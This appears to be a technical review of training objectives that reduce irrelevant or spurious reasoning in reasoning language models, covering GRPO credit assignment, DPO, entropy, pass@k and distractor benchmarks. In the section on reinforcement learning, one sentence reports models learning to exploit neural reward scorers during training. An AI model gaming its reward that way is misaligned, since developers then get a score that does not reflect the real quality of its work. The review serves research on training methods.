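# Training objectives that discourage language models from following spurious reasoning paths

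## How reasoning models are trained and where irrelevant reasoning gets credit

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few hundred to many thousands of tokens, which are the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time. A step here means a contiguous piece of the trace that researchers label or reward as a unit. Some steps have nothing to do with the question, and others rely on a feature of the question that has no bearing on the answer. A series of steps of either kind is called a spurious path.

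A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed many objectives meant to make spurious paths rarer, though they disagree about which steps are spurious and how much harm those steps do. Some objectives add a penalty or bonus to a reinforcement learning reward, and others fine-tune the model on edited or preferred traces. Most direct tests used openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, largely on mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to much larger models or other kinds of tasks.

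### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Long traces come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. A computer can do the scoring when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a general language model this way without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. In one published sample, the model squares both sides of an equation, works through to a fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

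In each round of this training, the current model first produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same question. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question. A program then compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek also rewarded responses for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, but placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. It avoided scoring responses with a second neural network because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training.

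The third stage turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than the others for the same question, and it sets the direction and size of the update. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For rollout i in a group with rewards r, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

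that is, the rollout's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the fourth stage the optimiser changes the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. GRPO limits how far one update can profit from moving a token's probability, and a further term discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

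Older methods trained a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished response was going. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), methods without a critic became the default for language models because sampling many responses to one prompt is easy, while a critic is usually a full-sized language model that doubles the memory needed. Dropping the critic saves memory but removes a way to give different tokens different advantages.

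### A worked example

Take the question "A shop that opened in 1987 sells pencils in boxes of 12. How many pencils are there in 7 boxes?" The opening year is a distractor, meaning material in the prompt that is irrelevant to the question but that the model may still reason about. Suppose the model produces these four rollouts.

| Rollout | Content of the trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
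|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 7 | 84 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Several sentences on how shops packed pencils in 1987, then 12 × 7 | 84 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Box size "adjusted" to 10 because of the year, then 10 × 7 | 70 | 0 | −1 |
| D | A remark that the year does not matter, then a slip in 12 × 7 | 74 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well and the advantages come out at exactly +1 and −1. (This uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) writes it. Dividing by one fewer would give ±0.87.)

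GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The digression about packing habits in rollout B therefore gets the same +1 as the multiplication, while the sensible remark in rollout D gets −1 because of a later arithmetic slip. The effect is larger on hard questions. If only one rollout in four had been correct, the mean would be 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43, and every token in the correct rollout would get about +1.73, including any digressions.

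Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this uniform credit from the mathematics of policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. When the only reward arrives at the end, the return and the group average are both the same at every position in the response, so the difference between them is also the same for every token. If a rollout succeeds because of one good step in the middle, training reinforces all its tokens equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, point out that such a reward also gives a specious argument that happens to end in the right answer the same value as a sound one.

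The original GRPO formula slightly reduces this effect because it averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a long response carries less weight than each token in a short one. Rollout B's digression makes the response longer and so reduces the weight of every token in it, but the tokens in the digression still carry the same weight as those in the multiplication.

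Digressions get a positive advantage in successful rollouts and a negative one in failed rollouts, so outcome rewards don't necessarily teach models to digress more over time. If digressing doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, the positive and negative updates should roughly cancel over many rollouts, leaving only noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) isolates this noise by splitting each token's update into a part that reflects the token's own contribution and a part that comes from all the other tokens. The second part dominates for tokens with little influence on the outcome. If digressions do make a correct answer less likely, outcome rewards will discourage them, but the effect is weak and takes many rollouts to show.

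So the case for a special objective differs between harmful and harmless digressions. The objective could speed up the correction of harmful ones, which the outcome reward already corrects slowly. Harmless ones face "no direct pressure" (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Giving Credit Where It's Due*), so redundant reasoning can persist in models that answer correctly.

Observations of trained models fit this account. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a close relative of it, and counted the distinct short token sequences in its responses. The proportion of distinct sequences fell as responses grew longer, which the researchers interpreted as the model adding repetition. The measure is crude, since a trace can repeat a phrase while making progress. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, found three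 recurring kinds of low-value text in correct traces: repeated segments, illegible or task-irrelevant passages, and further exploration after the solution is settled. Only some of this text is spurious in the sense of being unrelated to the question, but training rewards all of it when the answer is correct.

DeepSeekMath describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Different parts of a trace can then receive different advantages, but this requires a way to judge individual steps, which an answer key doesn't provide.

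### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning is one of three tools for shaping traces. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest: it trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training raises

J = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over the examples. In words, this is the sum, over every position t in the response, of the log of the probability that the model assigns to the example's actual next token, given the prompt and the example's text up to that point.

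DeepSeekMath describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in a common framework, in which each token's update is multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient depends on the reward in GRPO but is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, so a digression in an example trace gets the same weight as the deduction beside it. Fine-tuning can therefore discourage spurious paths only if someone removes them from the examples first. Even then, the model trains only on the remaining text, and the objective does not single out the deleted passage as something to avoid.

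Preference training supplies that contrast. Its data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. The standard loss comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and researchers usually call the method DPO. With y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the other, P for the model in training and P₀ for a frozen reference copy of it, the loss for one pair is

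L = −log σ( β log( P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the logarithm for the preferred response increases relative to the logarithm for the other response.

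At the start, the two copies agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, with β at 0.1. The difference inside σ becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. The pair also affects the parameters less, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model still ranks it. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the other response's log-probability falls further.

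If two responses open with the same text, the terms for that text cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the text after the responses diverge. A pair of traces that differs by one deleted digression therefore directs the training signal much more narrowly than an outcome reward does. The signal still extends beyond the digression, because the text after the deletion follows a different context in each response and its terms no longer cancel. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so its use on long reasoning traces is a later extension that needs separate evidence.

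### Two senses of exploration

Any of these tools could in principle train a model to write only the shortest direct derivation, but much productive reasoning looks aimless. In DeepSeek's sample, for example, the model discarded a page of algebra when it restarted. Useful exploration means trying an approach that may fail but could lead to a correct answer or rule out a wrong one, and a crude objective will penalize it along with spurious reasoning.

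The word "exploration" also has two meanings in this literature, which Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish. Exploration within a trace means that the model proposes an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another in a single response. Exploration across training is the variety among the rollouts that the model produces for the same question. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety because, as Mishra and colleagues note, when all the rollouts for a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

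Penalizing exploration within a trace can reduce exploration across training. If an objective takes reward away from every trace that abandons an approach, training lowers the probability of tokens that open an alternative, such as "wait" or "another way". These tokens are among the points where rollouts diverge from one another. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure with length penalties, which lower the reward as responses get longer. Strong length penalties quickly made the model's choices more uniform, and they argue that this stifles the discovery of valid solutions, particularly on difficult questions.

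Yet a model can explore less across rollouts while getting better at abandoning a bad path within a trace. Saha and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the trained ones spread their preferences less evenly over continuations that differed in meaning. The same training improved backtracking in mazes and recovery from distracting steps in mathematics.

A training objective therefore has to reduce spurious paths without losing useful exploration in either sense. Accuracy alone does not show whether it has done both, so researchers also track policy entropy and pass@k.

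### Policy entropy and pass@k

In reinforcement learning the model is also known as the policy, and policy entropy measures how spread out its choices of next token are. At a single position it is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Researchers average this over many positions and watch the average during training. In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents, the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. The cause is close to the heart of the method, because reinforcing successful rollouts concentrates probability on what they contain. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, identify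 tokens with positive advantages as the main driver of such collapses.

Entropy is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of ability. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that entropy closely tracked the diversity of its responses. However, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of instruction following. Accuracy could also keep rising while they held entropy near its starting level.

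Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score averages this over questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With larger k, a model can score well even if it rarely uses a reasoning path that leads to the answer.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves the two questions on a test with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@16 of about 0.91. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 0.45 while pass@16 falls to 0.50. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which questions share a pool of solution strategies. It proves that once strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some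 question.

Whether this trade-off appears in practice depends on the model, the training and the test conditions. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no trade-off at any k tested in a single training run, where plain GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 19.2% to 42.6% at k = 1 and from 62.7% to 69.4% at k = 32. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 questions before and after reinforcement learning, looking for a value of k at which the ranking of the two versions reversed. It found no reversal when responses could run to about 8,000 tokens, an apparent reversal without statistical support at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

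## Measuring how far irrelevant reasoning harms answers

A digression in a reasoning trace may not harm the answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 277,000 steps from mathematical traces, most of them labelled automatically. It found many steps that the solution probably did not need, and "double-checks" after the answer that rarely changed anything of substance. Such text wastes tokens, but removing it will not make a model more accurate. Before training against irrelevant reasoning, a developer should therefore find out whether that reasoning makes the model's answers worse.

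A developer can easily measure how a distractor affects accuracy by asking the same questions with and without it. It is much harder to show that reasoning about the distractor causes the errors, and that reducing this reasoning would therefore improve the answers. A model that misunderstands a question tends to write more and also to answer wrongly, so long traces and errors can occur together even if length does no harm.

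### Paired tests with distractors

A paired test is fair only if the distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by generating problems from formal logic. The model reads a set of rules and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined. *QMFOL* adds up to 20 distractor rules, for example by copying a real rule and replacing one of its conditions with a new property. These rules share terms with the real ones but cannot change the status of any conclusion. The table gives accuracy on 576 problems at each level.

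| Model | No distractors | 20 distractor rules | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 66.2% | −21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | −9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.9% | −9.4 |
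| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% | −26.4 |

Twenty extra rules also make the prompt about 600 tokens longer, and the added length alone might make the problems harder. To check, Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the original problems plus 600 tokens of placeholder text. It scored 75.7%, almost the same as without the padding, so nearly all of the loss came from the rules' content. Any paired test needs a control like this, but placeholder text is very easy to ignore, so the result is little guide to the effect of unrelated but interesting prose.

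Reasoning greatly reduced the harm from distractors for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers ran with and without it. Qwen3-32B also reasons, but it still had the largest loss. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found similar variation among open models on problems that needed only a four-step deduction. Most models did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and some reasoning and non-reasoning models still scored 100% with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

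Distractors can also cause errors without making the trace longer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Across 38 models, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of tokens did not change detectably. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often as before. In cases like these, the model makes an error and then reasons fluently from it, so a length penalty would have no excess text to act on.

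The size of the measured loss also depends on the choice of questions. A distractor cannot lower a model's score on a problem the model never solves. When Akimitsu excluded the model-problem pairs in which the model never answered the clean version correctly, the estimated loss rose from 12.6 points to 17.1. A test should therefore consist mostly of questions that the model can usually answer in their clean form.

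### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a broader test than logic or economics problems. It combines 11 existing datasets that cover answering questions from retrieved documents, difficult reasoning (including the 2025 AIME), alignment (including a test of social bias) and the use of software tools. Each model receives each of the 2,766 examples under four conditions: on its own, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative" (a distractor that another language model wrote to resemble the question). Six of the seven models scored as follows.

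| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 80% refers to the last row and is a relative drop in the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. Most of that drop comes from one tool-use test, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average over the 11 datasets. The 8-billion-parameter model falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a drop of 29% compared with 38% for the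 harmonic mean.

The drops in accuracy also vary widely across tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one of the document datasets and from 94.0% to 60.5% on the social bias test, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on the AIME. The AIME score of gpt-oss-120b fell by 3 points, or about one question in a 30-question competition. Distractors can also do serious harm in competition mathematics, since DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the AIME. But most of the training studies use mathematics, where distractors harm some models the least.

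NoisyBench has weaker guarantees than the logic problems. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the question, but they had no formal proof that a machine-written passage leaves the correct answer unchanged. Some hard negatives may therefore be closer to misinformation than to irrelevant material.

The researchers also measured how similar each distractor was to its question, using numerical representations of the sentences, and sorted the pairs into five groups. Accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose from the least similar group to the most similar. Long distractors did not by themselves lead to long responses, which suggests that the extra tokens went to working out whether a plausible passage was relevant. In a separate test, the models' word choices became less certain as the number of hard negatives grew from zero to ten.

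Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning in the presence of distractors often makes answers worse, but their result on distractor similarity does not establish this. A more similar distractor could lengthen the trace and separately make the question harder, in which case shortening the trace would not help. The paper also proposes a reward for identifying the useful material in the prompt, but its case for the benchmark does not depend on the reward.

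### Accuracy as reasoning gets longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, three models from OpenAI's o-series, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they included a token budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and instructed the model to use all of it. For the o-series models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. They then compared average accuracy across budgets. In the natural setup, they prompted the model to analyze each question step by step, without mentioning a budget. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank.

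The simplest task is counting. A prompt begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with a question about how many fruits there are. One to five distractors separate the two, either irrelevant numerical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code. The answer is always 2. There are 2,500 questions for each type of distractor, with 500 for each number of distractors.

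With numerical distractors and little or no reasoning, all the models were nearly perfect in the controlled setup. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both setups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell most steeply, from about 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, with five distractors in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, with at most a slight decline in the natural setup, though it wrote shorter traces than the other two. With Python distractors, Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, R1 changed little, and o3 started lower but improved with more reasoning.

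The traces give some idea of what went wrong. Models often picked up the distractors early, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible when all of it is relevant.

A variant of the task imitated famous puzzles. One question gives the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox and began its complicated solution. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy in the controlled setup, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. The wording of a question can therefore start a model on a spurious path, which a test that only inserts extra material would miss.

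In the second task, models used real data to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, based on facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Gema and colleagues drew 500 students from the dataset and measured the typical size of the prediction error. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mostly on study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and the errors increased. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also got worse with larger budgets, while Qwen3-32B got better. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear decline.

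Adding examples largely fixed this problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours at every reasoning budget, and all the models except o3-mini stopped getting worse as they reasoned longer. In their reasoning traces, the models appeared to look for the most similar students among the examples and base the prediction on those. This matters for deciding whether to train at all, since changing the prompt may remove a dependence on misleading features with much less effort.

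The third task was 200 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which property. The grids ranged from 5×5 to 8×8, and all sizes except 8×8 included distracting clues. In the natural setup, accuracy fell as responses got longer for all nine models. The models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest responses, but in the longest they tried many configurations and kept returning to deductions they had already made.

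Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the results do not apply to all reasoning. In the same kind of test on several standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

### Whether length causes the errors

DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% comes from the natural setup, which compares responses to the same question, so it can't be due to hard questions producing both longer traces and more errors. But early confusion in some attempts could still explain the fall if it makes those attempts both run longer and fail.

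This effect alone can produce a steep decline. Suppose a model misreads a question in 40% of its attempts, and that those attempts always fail and run longer than the rest, which always succeed. Among five attempts, the shortest is wrong only if the model misread the question all five times, so it is correct 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the time. The longest is correct only if the model never misread the question, which happens 0.6⁵, or 8%, of the time. Accuracy drops from 99% for the shortest attempt to 8% for the longest, even though stopping earlier would not have corrected any of the failed attempts.

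The controlled setup avoids this problem because researchers set the budget before the model writes anything, so the budget cannot depend on whether the model has become confused. Results for counting with numerical distractors differ considerably between the two setups.

| Model | Larger assigned budget | Longer natural response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
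| OpenAI o3-mini and o3 | Near-perfect throughout | Near-perfect, with a slight fall for o3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Rises with several distractors | Falls with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Falls steeply |

The decline also appears in the controlled setup, which is the better test, for the Claude models but not for DeepSeek R1 or the two Qwen models, so the natural results for those three are weak evidence that longer reasoning does harm. The two setups differ even more on the logic puzzles. Accuracy fell with natural length in every model, but a larger assigned budget improved it in four of them (the three Claude models and o3-mini) and had no clear effect on most of the others. For DeepSeek R1 on these puzzles, the paper's main text describes a pronounced decline in the controlled setup, but its appendix describes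 a flat or noisy trend.

Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore more aimlessly without an explicit budget, and that having one may make them more careful. That could be true, but the same pattern would appear if confused attempts simply ran longer, which requires no assumption about how models respond to budgets.

The prompt in the controlled setup requires the model to use all of its thinking tokens, so a model that has already found the answer must keep writing, and the distractors are the most obvious material left to write about. Any decline then shows that forced length does harm, but not that the length a model would choose does. The researchers also tried a gentler prompt that told the models they need not use the whole budget. The Claude models still declined on the counting questions, which makes the result more convincing for them. The zero-budget condition also turns reasoning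 off and changes the instructions, so comparing it with the other budgets mixes the effects of several changes.

Other experiments that set the amount of reasoning in advance have given mixed results. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false premises, which are a harder test than irrelevant material. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to medium effort reduced the success rate of one type of misleading context from 39.6% to 36.1%, but moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from low to high effort increased it from 61.7% to 65.0%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0% at medium effort, even though accuracy on clean questions improved by more than six points. Together with the logic results for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, this suggests that more reasoning can help or hurt, depending on the model and the task.

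Counting how often a trace mentions a distractor is also not enough to show how much the distractor harmed the answer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images mentioned distractors in their wrong answers more often than the base models did. But reasoning models usually write more, so they have more chances to mention anything in the image. A model may also mention a distractor while deciding to ignore it.

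### Abandoned branches as a cause of error

The content of a trace may be a better guide than its length. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) examined how much of a trace consists of attempts that the model gave up. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram of connected steps and mark the steps that belong to failed or abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of marked steps divided by the total number of steps, so a trace with 16 steps, 4 of them in an abandoned attempt, scores 0.25. The marking does not depend on the final answer, so a trace that reaches a wrong answer without ever changing course scores zero.

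The researchers collected 16 traces per question from ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. To remove the effect of question difficulty, they subtracted each question's average from the values for its traces before calculating correlations. Longer traces were usually less accurate, and so were traces with a larger share of checking and restating, although Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern for checking in mathematics. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor, with higher values linked to lower accuracy in all ten models and both subjects.

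Feng and colleagues also used the failed-step fraction to choose between responses, sampling 64 for each question and selecting the one with the lowest fraction. On the 2025 AIME, this improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, and it generally did better than choosing the shortest response. The result shows that the fraction predicts which responses are correct, but it isn't the causal evidence that Feng and colleagues describe, because selecting traces with few failed branches would work just as well if those branches were only a symptom of confusion.

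Their other experiment comes closer to testing causation. The researchers took 80 traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b that had ended in wrong answers, and located the first and last failed branch in each. For each branch, they cut the trace off where the branch ended and had the model continue eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The percentages below are the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

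| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. Since the same model continued from the same earlier text, the difference must come from the deleted passage. This is the best evidence that text in a trace can harm later reasoning, even after the model has switched to another approach. Replacing the branch with a summary kept most of the benefit in three of the four cases, which suggests that the details of the failed attempt did more harm than the information that it had failed.

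However, the experiment does not show that failed branches are especially harmful. Every trace ended in a wrong answer, so the later parts probably contained the error, and deleting almost any late passage might have helped. A fair comparison would delete an equally long passage of ordinary reasoning from the same traces, but the experiment did not do this. It also left out traces that ended in correct answers, where failed branches may have been useful exploration.

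Abandoned branches also differ from spurious paths. They include sensible attempts that did not work out, but not irrelevant ideas that the model never gave up. To test whether irrelevant steps in particular do harm, a developer could adapt the method by deleting those steps from both correct and incorrect traces, deleting ordinary passages of the same length from separate copies for comparison, and having the model continue from each version.

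### Evidence on the newest models

Most of these measurements come from models that are no longer at the frontier. The most recent study of trace length, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026), tests eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 27 datasets about finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Within datasets, longer traces went with lower accuracy. For two of the three models in the length analysis, accuracy on the longest traces fell below the same model's accuracy when it answered directly. The study added no distractors and did not assign trace lengths, so its results have the same problem as the natural setup, and harder questions within a dataset may also have led to longer traces.

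Paired distractor results exist for several recent large models. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 1 to 9 points on the logic problems, compared with 26 for Qwen3-32B. On the economics problems, Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate of the 38 models Akimitsu tested and among the least affected by the irrelevant passage. A result from a small open model is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model could gain from training. Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no distractor or trace-length test of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4.

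## Deciding which reasoning steps count as spurious

An objective that penalizes spurious steps needs a rule for finding them, and the rules researchers use often classify the same step differently. This invented puzzle gives an example: "Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev ran a race in heavy rain, with no ties. Ana finished immediately ahead of Ben. Ben did not finish second. Cleo finished last. Who won?" The only order that fits is Dev, Ana, Ben, Cleo, and the rain is irrelevant. Suppose a model writes the eight steps below. The last column gives an invented probability that the model would answer "Dev" if it had to stop after that step, starting from 0.25 before the first step.

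| Step | Text | Role | Probability of "Dev" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy rain tends to slow runners with a long stride. | Digression | 0.25 |
| 2 | Suppose Ana came first. Then Ben came second, which the clues forbid. | Justified dead end | 0.35 |
| 3 | Alternatively, suppose Ana came second. Then Ben came third. | Start of the correct case | 0.55 |
| 4 | Alternatively, suppose Ana came third. Then Ben came fourth. | Premature switch | 0.45 |
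| 5 | But Cleo came last, so that fails. | End of the detour | 0.55 |
| 6 | Back to Ana second and Ben third. Cleo came last, so Dev won. | Solution | 0.95 |
| 7 | Check: Ana is just ahead of Ben, Ben is not second, Cleo is last. | First check | 0.95 |
| 8 | Check again: all three clues hold, so Dev won. | Repeated check | 0.95 |

The next table shows the labels for this trace under the main rules and some of their variants, assuming "Dev" first becomes the model's most likely answer after step 3.

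| A step is spurious if it... | Steps flagged |
|---|---|
| has nothing to do with the question | 1 |
| does not raise the probability of the correct answer | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| does not raise that probability above its previous peak | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| repeats an earlier step | 8 |
| comes after the trace states the answer | 7, 8 |
| comes after the model could already have given the answer | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
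| belongs to an abandoned attempt | 2, 4, 5 |
| leaves an approach that could still succeed | 4 |
| is invalid, although the final answer is correct | none |

Each rule flags a different set of steps. Step 3 is the only step that none of them flags, and a search for the word "alternatively" would flag it.

### Relevance to the question

The first rule is the closest to the everyday meaning of "spurious", and it catches the remark about long strides. It works less well when a step relies on a misleading feature. For example, "Dev runs well in the rain, so Dev won" would address the question directly and still be spurious. The rule can also wrongly flag a step that mentions the rain only to dismiss it, because such a step can look irrelevant.

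Zhou and colleagues define a step's relevance more precisely, by which later steps use it. A judge model, which is a language model that labels another model's output, links pairs of steps and marks whether the later step depends on the earlier one, merely benefits from it as context, or restates it. A step is a dead end if no chain of links leads from it to the final answer. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with ordinary GRPO, about 20% to 25% of steps were dead ends, according to three different judges.

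Links alone cannot show whether a step is right. If an answer depends on a claim about how well Dev runs in the rain, that claim would count as essential even if it were wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the links with a measure of progress towards the correct answer. Justified dead ends cause a different problem. Steps 2 and 5 of the race trace aren't needed to find an order that fits the clues, but they are needed to prove that no other order does.

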